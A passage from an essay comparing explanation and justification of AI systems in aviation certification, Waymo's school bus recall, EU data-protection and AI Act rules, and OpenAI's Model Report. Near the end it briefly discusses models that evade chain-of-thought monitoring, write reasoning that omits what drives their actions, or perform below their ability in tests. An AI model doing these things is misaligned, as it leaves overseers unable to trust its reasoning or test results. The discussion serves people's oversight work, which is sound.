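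EXP-09 concerns explanations after a flight. EASA wants applicants to provide a way to record and later retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. After an accident, investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs and see where cooperation between person and system failed. On an aircraft, the memory also has to survive a crash.

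A record of inputs and outputs shows what happened but doesn't explain it. Issue 02 covers only models that developers "freeze" before approval, though, so the model involved in an accident should be the same one EASA examined. Investigators could run it again on the recorded inputs and then alter them, just as the lender's model could be rerun with a higher income. They might learn, for instance, that a detector that missed a truck would have found it if the sun had been higher. This works only if the recorder keeps the inputs in full, because a compressed copy of the camera's video might produce a different output from the one the crew saw.

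### Explanations for the people using the system

The second kind of explanation, which EASA calls operational explainability, is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers at work. They need to know how the system reached a result, in terms that suit their job and in time to act on it. A pilot may have only a few seconds, and no use for the details of a network that a developer may spend weeks studying. EASA proposes judging these explanations by whether they are understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of abstraction. The explanations can include the confidence level and warnings from the monitors.

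EASA lists explanations as one of several influences on trust, which also include past experience with the system and how predictable it is. It does not assume that explanations should increase trust, and it notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more. A pilot who relies less on a failing system after such a warning has used the explanation well.

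These explanations can support part of the justification. At Level 2, one reason to accept a system is that the pilot can override it. But an override helps only if she can tell when to use it, and she may need an accurate, timely explanation to do that. EASA similarly wrote in its September paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An applicant could support the claim that the explanations work with behavioural evidence, by planting faults in a simulator and counting how often pilots override the system when they should and how often they do so when they shouldn't.

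### Learning assurance

With conventional aviation software, engineers break down a system's requirements into requirements for its parts and show that each part meets them. This doesn't work for the inside of a neural network, because nobody can name the requirement that a particular weight fulfils. EASA therefore adds learning assurance, a set of planned steps a company takes to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. These steps should produce a model that meets its requirements, handles variations in its inputs and performs well on new data.

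The process resembles AMLAS, the York method for assuring machine-learning components. The applicant defines the model's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work. For a camera system, these might include ranges of light, visibility and viewing angle. The applicant must then check that the data cover those conditions. After training and testing the model, engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. EASA also has objectives for checking whether the verification was adequate.

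One of the objectives asks for bounds on how well the model generalises. EASA's guidance leaves room for different bounds, but a simple one from statistics shows the idea. If a team tests a finished model on *n* independent cases that it did not use in training, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2*n* )

Suppose a runway detector is wrong on 1 percent of 10,000 test images. With δ set at 0.05, the second term is about 0.012, so the team can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 2.2 percent. The formula doesn't describe how the detector works, so the bound would hold even for a network that nobody understood. The bound also doesn't explain why the detector missed the runway in any particular image. It can still help to justify using the detector if an error rate of 2.2 percent is low enough for the job.

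The bound has two conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The test images must come from the same mix of conditions as real flights, so the argument depends heavily on the operational design domain and the checks on the data. The images must also be independent, but consecutive frames from one approach are nearly identical. Very low error rates are even harder to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million landings, a team would need about three million independent test landings without a failure.

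EASA accepts that applicants cannot yet meet some of its objectives for the most critical systems. In conventional aircraft certification, levels A and B are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For models trained on labelled data, EASA will at first refuse applications whose machine-learning part includes items at either level. For models that learn from unlabelled data, where methods such as generalisation bounds are less mature, it will accept only level D, the second lowest.

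EASA considers explanation impractical unless learning assurance has established confidence in the model's performance. But it also wants explanation methods to support learning assurance, for instance by exposing bias. A team can alternate between the two. If a saliency map shows that a runway detector is responding to the grass beside the runway, the team can collect images of runways in deserts and snow and test the detector again.

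### An aircraft that taxis itself

EASA's concept paper includes use cases that EASA developed with companies, including one with Boeing for a system that taxis an aircraft automatically. Boeing was still investigating the idea when it presented the system at an EASA conference. The system belongs to Level 2 if pilots supervise it and can override it.

Suppose that such a system listens to the controller's instructions, reads them back over the radio, plans a route and follows it. A controller tells the aircraft to taxi towards its departure runway and stop before another runway that crosses the route. Under EASA's objectives, the applicant's task might look like this:

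| Task | What to explain | What to justify | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the clearance | To pilots: the instruction as the system understood it. To engineers: which words it confuses, and in what conditions. | It rarely mishears, and someone catches most of its mistakes. | Tests with different accents and poor radio reception; trials of the readback |
| Planning the route | To pilots: the planned route on a map. To engineers: the planning rules, if conventional software does this job. | The route obeys the clearance. | Ordinary software assurance |
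| Avoiding obstacles | To pilots: why the aircraft is braking. To engineers: which parts of the image the detector responds to. | It detects vehicles and aircraft in all the conditions for which it has approval, and pilots can take over if it fails. | Tests on new images; saliency maps; simulator trials with planted faults |

The readback explains to the controller how the system interpreted her instruction, so she can correct a mistake before the aircraft moves. But it is faithful only if the route planner uses the same interpretation that produced the readback. If one program repeats the controller's words and another works out their meaning for the planner, the readback could be perfect while the aircraft follows a different instruction. An engineer could check from the design whether the readback and the planner use the same interpretation, without any post-hoc method.

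Driving onto an active runway could cause a catastrophic collision. If an error in the machine-learning part could lead directly to a collision, that part would probably need assurance level A, which EASA will not yet accept. EASA also tells applicants not to reduce the assurance level of items inside the machine-learning part. Protection against these errors would probably have to come from outside that part, for example from conventional software that stops the aircraft before every runway until a pilot confirms the crossing. Such protection would do more to justify the system than a better explanation of its speech recognition.

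### When a network resists explanation

The usual objection to these demands is that nobody can reliably explain a large neural network. EASA acknowledges the "black box" as a general concern about machine learning, and the CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, which draws on EASA's framework, calls it a typical criticism. Some companies avoid the problem. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards are pushing certain applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which includes the expert systems of the 1980s.

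EASA concedes that learning assurance may not make complex models such as neural networks transparent enough, and that current technology may not meet some of the agency's objectives. It says companies should make these models as transparent as practicable and reduce the remaining risk by other means. Together with the exclusion of the most critical uses, this makes explainability a less absolute requirement than it first appears.

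The remaining risk is difficult to estimate because tests alone may miss part of it, as they could have with the ventilator model. The safest approach is to assume that the model might produce any output it can, and to show that the rest of the system can handle it. The stop before each runway follows this approach because it works however badly the model has misheard. This approach is much harder to apply when a model has wide authority and no independent system can check its outputs.

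EASA's approach is harder to apply to large language models, which EASA has put in a category that Issue 02 does not yet cover. Lufthansa Group and EASA have been investigating the use of one as a troubleshooting assistant. The assistant may not need qualification if technicians confirm every fault it suggests by their own inspection. But if they start replacing parts on its suggestion without checking, Lufthansa will have to justify that reliance, and the methods EASA suggests for image networks will be of little help.

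## Driverless taxis, crash statistics and the school bus investigation

No driver can override a driverless taxi, so its operator has to show that the software drives safely largely on its own. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities. It argues that they are safe, citing a safety case and a record of far fewer crashes than human drivers have. Since October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, has been asking Waymo why its cars drive past school buses that have stopped for children.

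### The claim of no unreasonable risk

The main claim of Waymo's safety case is that its cars can drive without a human and pose no unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) takes the principle of "no unreasonable risk" from established standards for car safety. The claim allows some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is reasonable, just as the lender had to defend a threshold of 0.6.

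Waymo says on its safety website that it groups hazards and sets acceptance criteria for them. It then tests each new version of the software or hardware against criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the fleet. The website does not give the values a new version has to reach. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo also has a procedure for checking whether the claims, arguments and evidence in its safety case are credible.

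Much of the evidence gathered before a release is behavioural evidence from simulation. Waymo tests how well its software avoids collisions compared with a model of a sober human driver who is looking at the danger. In another study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

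After a release, Waymo monitors its cars and counts their crashes to check whether its approval process works. It says these counts cannot establish whether a car is safe enough, and it uses the safety case for that.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The rates are vehicles involved in crashes per million miles:

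| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires, and the data for human drivers come from police records. The human benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also assumes that police records miss 32 percent of human crashes with injuries, which raises the injury benchmark by almost half. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

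Waymo plots 95 percent confidence intervals around its figures, using an exact method based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. These intervals matter most for serious injuries, where Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 95 percent. That implies about 58 predicted crashes and about 3 actual ones. An exact Poisson interval around 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so if 58 is the right number for human drivers, the interval for the reduction is 85 to 99 percent. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a difference.

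Earlier comparisons gave similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison over 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's injury crash rate was 80 percent lower than the human rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Insurance claims do not depend on police records, so their agreement with the crash data is reassuring, although the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out that research with Waymo.

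Academic journals have reviewed the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo also cites an independent audit, but it covered only remote assistance, in which staff respond to queries sent by the cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust the benchmark for the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

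### Passing stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a school bus was stopped in Atlanta with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car approached from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. It continued down the other side, past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

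The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents. The Robot Report writes that in one of them the student was still in the road, and that five came after Waymo had assured the district that a software update would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. In November Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall.

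On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to respond. As justification, Waymo had to say whether it believed that its approach to school buses complied with every applicable law, and on what basis. NHTSA also wanted "a brief explanation of each Waymo ADS's decision-making" (ADS means automated driving system) for every incident, and video alongside the path the software had planned and the movements it had predicted for other road users. If these did not make the behaviour clear, Waymo had to add whatever else had influenced the decision.

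The planned paths and predicted movements are real steps in the software's decision process, like the tissue map in DeepMind's eye-disease system, so they avoid some of the doubts about post-hoc methods. For instance, an investigator can use them to see that the software predicted a bus would move, but she would still need to find out why it made that prediction.

A week later, Waymo announced a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how the behaviour came about:

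1. The software was designed to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
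4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's engineers found this cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. They changed the software so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus. Waymo installed the update on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

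The incidents continued, with 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January 2026, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update was complete. The total is not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked it confidential.

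### Why the crash rate doesn't settle the matter

None of the reported school bus incidents ended in a collision, so they aren't counted in the crash table and don't refute Waymo's claim that its cars crash less often than people do. But the low crash rate doesn't explain why the cars passed the buses, and it would be a poor way to discover such a fault. If one of the cars had seriously injured a child, the number of serious crashes would have risen from about 3 to 4, and the reduction relative to human drivers would have fallen from 95 to 93 percent.

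The record also combines many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because splitting the miles would make the statistics less precise. At two million miles a week, the faulty August release covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or about 7 percent of the total, so the low average mostly reflects other releases. That release had presumably passed Waymo's approval process too, which challenges the safety case more directly than it challenges the crash statistics.

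Twelve citations in 18 million miles is one for every 1.5 million miles. The share of school bus encounters that go wrong is a better measure, because a car can pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a local news station that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle. With that number and the dates of the incidents, the agency could calculate how often the cars failed before and after the update.

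The absence of collisions is weak evidence that passing the buses was harmless. Suppose that each of the 32 incidents in Austin and Atlanta carried the same independent probability *p* of a collision. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing no collisions is given by:

(1 − *p*)³² = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.09

The incidents are therefore compatible with a risk as high as 9 percent each time a car passed a bus. Waymo's separate reason for thinking the risk was lower is that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while the cars passed the buses. That is plausible but needs its own evidence.

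Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Peña is confident the cars are safer around school buses. He may be right, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in an incident in Austin in January 2026. But Texas law requires drivers to stop no matter how badly other people drive. It is also hard to call a risk reasonable if a software update can remove it. Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses and still decided on a recall.

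A similar disagreement arose over a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. This is a good defence of the car's braking, but the comparison begins when the child appears, so it doesn't show whether 17 miles per hour was a sensible speed there. NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and Blad reports that it covers how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

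### What the explanation added

Unlike the crash rate, Waymo's account of the cause showed which software releases had the fault, which cars therefore needed an update, and what the engineers had to change. Outsiders could also test the account. If the August release was the whole cause and the update removed it, Waymo's cars should have stopped passing school buses after 17 November 2025.

The incidents continued after the update, so either it did not fully work or something else was also causing cars to pass buses. At least one incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question to remote assistance: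 "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

In this case the software had stopped the car correctly and sent the employee the right question. Changing how the software treats priority vehicles would not have helped. Giving the employee a better view of the bus might have, and so might requiring the car to stay stopped while its own sensors detect a stop arm. The recall report explained a pattern (a global explanation), and the safety board explained one event (a local explanation). NHTSA was right to ask for both kinds.

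Some of the Atlanta incidents may have had another cause. The district counted its nine incidents from May 2025, three months before the August release. If any of them happened before the release, the recall report's explanation doesn't cover them either.

The update could have sharply reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA may have had almost a year of later incidents to count. Waymo was also driving more, at over three million miles a week in the first half of 2026. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

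A more direct test would be to run both the old and the new software on recordings of the original incidents. If the old software drives on and the new software waits, the explanation is probably right for those incidents. Waymo says it validated the update before installing it, but its recall report does not describe the tests.

### What road regulators require

US federal law does not require a safety case before a company puts driverless cars on the road. NHTSA steps in when it suspects a defect, so it demanded explanations only after the cars had passed the buses.

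California issues its own permits. Waymo cites its comparison with human crash rates in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing services. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for the cars themselves, proposed rules in 2025 that would make companies submit a safety case with their applications.

In Britain, the Law Commissions recommended in 2022 that developers submit a safety case when they seek authorisation for a self-driving vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details of applications to later regulations, but it requires the vehicle to be able to drive safely and legally. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Waymo's crash table would not be enough to show that its cars meet this standard, because it compares them with average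 drivers, including careless ones.

The British test covers how a vehicle drives, not how its software reaches decisions. It would still have revealed the school bus problem more readily than a crash rate does. Under the test, driving legally means an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence, so passing a stopped school bus would count against a car even if nobody was hurt.

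## European law on single decisions and on whole models

NHTSA questioned Waymo on the public's behalf, but European Union law also lets people demand an explanation themselves when a company's automated decision seriously affects them. Under separate rules, the EU expects developers of the most capable AI models to justify to regulators why each model's risks are acceptable.

### A refused phone contract

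The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give her point of view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Tajouri and colleagues, some researchers criticised the GDPR's wording as too imprecise and doubted that a right to an explanation was feasible.

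The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, the company went to court and claimed that a trade secret protected it from saying more.

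The company had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough. The score she received indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her a bad risk even for 10 euros a month.

"Equal weighting" can be true and still tell a customer almost nothing. Suppose that an invented company gives each applicant between 0 and 100 points for each of three factors and takes the average, and that the phone operator refuses anyone below 60:

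score = (date of birth + address + sex) / 3

50 = (80 + 10 + 60) / 3

The three factors have equal weight, but this applicant's address earned her only 10 points. With an address worth 40, she would have reached 60 and got the contract. To see this, she needs to know how many points the company awards for each address, which the weights do not show.

A court in Vienna had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who asked for the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its account was true.

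The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation like the one for the refused loan.

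The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible account that did not match the real calculation would breach the GDPR, however well the customer understood it. The Court applied this to the puzzling score by requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the assessment behind the refusal and the one it described to CK.

A faithful counterfactual can still leave out other factors that mattered. If the invented company gives men 90 points for their sex instead of 60, a man with the same date of birth and address would also have reached 60. The company could truthfully tell the applicant about her address without telling her this. The judgment requires the company to make clear which of her personal data it used, so it would have to disclose that it used her sex, but it is not clear that it would have to disclose how much difference her sex made. *Automated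 credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, states that the customer must also be able to understand how the company used the data. That would cover the effect of her sex, but the press release is not binding.

The judgment also leaves CK with no direct way to check what the company tells her. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or the comparison with other people's scores. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. An authority with the full calculation can test whether the explanation is true, but this takes time. The Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria.

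Even with a perfect explanation, CK would not know whether the refusal was right. The Court of Justice says the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision. CK could use an explanation to argue that her address is weak evidence of whether she pays her bills. But Dun & Bradstreet's explanation does not have to include evidence that addresses predict unpaid bills, or a defence of the operator's threshold.

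### Decisions that people make with an AI system's help

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, which Tajouri and colleagues describe as relatively rare. More often, software makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers some of these decisions too. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

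The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment and education. The organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that having an employee make the final decision does not remove this duty.

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant after reading her credit score and payslips. The bank might have to explain that the software rated the applicant's risk of default at 0.8, that the officer took this into account, and that the applicant's debt exceeded the bank's limit of 45 percent of income. This explanation comes closer to a justification than a list of how much each factor contributed to the score, because it names the rule the officer applied, though the bank would still not have to justify setting the limit at 45 percent.

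It is less clear when people can use this right. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both Article 86 and most of the rules on high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments did not change the general start date, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

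Article 86 probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so until they apply, a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. They also include the developer's duty to supply the information a bank would need for a good explanation. A court might read the text differently, but someone refused a loan in 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

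The amended Act applies to high-risk systems that were already on the market before the new rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, a bank still using its 2026 scoring software in 2029 without significant design changes would owe applicants no explanation under Article 86. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

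### University places in France

Parcoursup, the French university admissions platform, shows that a correct explanation may do little for the person who receives it. Pupils submit ten choices without ranking them. Universities assess the applicants for each course, some by hand and others with their own software. The platform then matches applicants to places with the Gale-Shapley algorithm, which is designed so that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to the matches they were given. The previous platform often had to draw lots between applicants of equal merit for popular subjects, which France's highest administrative court found had no legal basis.

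Suppose a psychology course fills its last place with the applicant it ranked 310th. The university could tell a refused applicant that she ranked 430th and that 310th would have been enough. This explanation is true, short and easy to understand, and it includes the sort of counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested. She would then ask why she ranked 430th. If the university answered that it had used grades, she could ask why grades should count for more than her motivation.

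Applicants do seem to react in this way. Regional education authorities receive roughly 23,000 appeals each year, and Tajouri and colleagues report that a single department can also receive 500 to 1,000 direct requests. Some universities answer these requests with standard replies that their legal and academic staff have prepared. A fuller account of the algorithm would not help applicants whose complaint is about merit rather than legality.

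A woman with a good academic record applied for a master's degree in notarial law through a separate platform for postgraduate courses. When the university rejected her, she felt that nobody had considered her internships in the profession. An explanation could show whether she was right. If she was, the university would still have to justify not counting them.

The number of appeals is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who lose a place have a reason to appeal however well a university justifies its decision. In a 2019 survey, a minority of students, 27 percent, called the platform unfair. One head of a psychology department admitted that very good candidates may miss out because places are limited. No criteria can give every good student her first choice when there are too few places, so a university could at most justify how it shares them out. To do that, it would have to defend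 its use of grades and say who decided how many places there should be, and a standard reply about the procedure does neither.

EU law would give these applicants little help. The GDPR's right does not apply where university staff make the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers AI systems used in education, but a matching algorithm with fixed, human-written rules may not count as an AI system. Even if either provision applied, it would entitle applicants only to an explanation.

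### The Model Report

A general-purpose model can answer questions on almost any subject, so nobody could explain all of its outputs in advance. For the most capable of these models, which the AI Act calls general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU instead wants the developer to assess and reduce the risks of the model as a whole. A code of practice sets out how developers can do this. The EU states in its 2026 amendments that such codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Following the code therefore does not automatically prove that a developer complies with the Act, although a developer may rely on a code that has been officially assessed as adequate.

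The code's chapter on safety and security requires developers to write a Safety and Security Model Report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company behind ChatGPT meets the requirement. The report's main parts have different purposes:

| Part of the Model Report | What it contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What the model is and how it behaves | Describes the model, but need not explain how it produces its outputs |
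| Reasons for accepting the risks | An argument that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable | Justifies the model |
| Conditions for lapse | Foreseeable changes that would undermine that argument | Limits the justification |
| External evaluations | Findings and opinions from people outside the company | Tests the justification |

OpenAI writes that it documents "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". Systemic risks are risks of severe harm, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI considers four kinds: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control over a model. It has defined three tiers of capability for each kind except manipulation. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological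 and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests whether it may have reached a new tier. It then decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If it is not, OpenAI must add safeguards or hold the model back. This process is structured broadly like a safety case, but unlike Buhl and colleagues' sketch, OpenAI's framework sets no acceptable probability of catastrophe. An outsider would therefore struggle to show that a particular justification had failed.

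### When the reasons stop holding

OpenAI treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect it to better tools. A low score is therefore not enough for an inability argument. The developer also has to allow for later gains:

test score + later gains < threshold

Suppose the threshold on a test is 60 percent and a new model scores 40. The argument holds as long as better prompts and tools add less than 20 percentage points. If they have typically added 10 to earlier models, the developer has a reasonable margin. If someone releases a tool that adds 25, the argument fails even though nobody has changed the model.

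OpenAI says its documented justification for accepting a model's risks includes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Its framework gives general examples, such as further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses that increase the risk, or a serious incident. If such a change materially undermines the justification, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update the Model Report as appropriate. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

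Numerical conditions would be more useful to a regulator. She could check whether a new tool had added 20 points to a test score, but she and the developer could argue at length about whether a change was "material". A specific condition also makes it harder for a company to decide after an incident that its original reasons were broad enough to cover it.

Outside evaluators could check the margin, but OpenAI does not firmly commit to using them. It says it "may" seek input from experts, including independent testers and people who try to break its safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group considers outside opinions where these are "available and appropriate". A regulator reading a Model Report would want to know what the outsiders had access to and whether they agreed with the company's conclusion.

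### How much of this is explanation

As OpenAI describes the process, very little of the Model Report depends on knowing how a model produces its outputs. The evidence consists of capability tests, attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous behaviour, expert opinion and monitoring after release. A company could collect all of this without being able to explain any of the model's answers. There may be little test evidence on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI is still developing its approach and expects monitoring to work better than tests before release.

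Loss of control is an exception. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers can monitor it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's second tier for loss of control includes models that can evade this monitoring. In the third tier, monitoring a model and its chain of thought no longer reliably reveals whether it is evading human control.

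A developer that relies on this kind of monitoring is using the chain of thought as an explanation of what the model is doing, so the text has to be faithful. If it leaves out what drives the model's actions, a monitor can read all of it and still miss the danger. The ventilator team's reliance on DeepLIFT raised the same problem. A developer could at least run a simple check by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning is an incomplete account of how the model reached that answer.

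For most other claims in a Model Report, an explanation would be useful but not essential. For the claim that a model cannot help a novice make a weapon, for example, thorough tests with novices are more direct evidence than a study of the network's internal workings, unless the model may be performing below its ability in those tests.

### Whether the AI Act avoids justification

Tajouri and colleagues observe that the AI Act uses the language of accountability but avoids the term "justification" and does not frame its obligations that way. They see this as a gap in the law. They focus on high-risk systems, and they are largely right with respect to the people those systems affect, because Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision but not a justification of it.

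That claim is too broad for the Act as a whole. A developer whose system falls within Annex III can treat it as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The developer must document that assessment before putting the system on the market, and the authorities can ask to see it. Another rule lets companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias. They must record why this was "strictly necessary" and why other data would not have worked. In both cases the company has to argue that something meets a legal standard, which is a justification whatever term the Act uses.

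The Model Report is the clearest counterexample, since it must include reasons for accepting a model's risks. But Tajouri and colleagues could fairly reply that this requirement, the EU's most explicit demand for justification, comes from the code of practice, which has less legal force than the Act.

They could also reply that the people affected see none of these arguments. CK can find out that her address counted against her, but if Dun & Bradstreet has a good argument for using addresses, it may be in a file that only the authorities can read. The 2026 amendments partly remedy this by giving public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, access to documentation through the authorities that supervise AI systems. Such a body could compare the explanation a company gave a customer with the justification it prepared for its regulator, and if they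 contained conflicting accounts of what the system does, at least one would be wrong.

### Enforcement in Europe and California

Developers of general-purpose models have had obligations under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the website ComplianceHub.Wiki. The 2026 amendments strengthen the powers of the Commission's AI Office over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the AI Office inspects a company, it can demand "correct or complete answers or explanations" and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that the company fails to give them. It can also fine a company for supplying misleading information.

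These inspections could restore explanation to a system that otherwise relies mostly on justification. If a developer had argued from test results that its chatbot would refuse dangerous requests, and the chatbot then answered some, an inspector could not learn why from those results. She could ask the company to find out, as NHTSA asked Waymo about each school bus.

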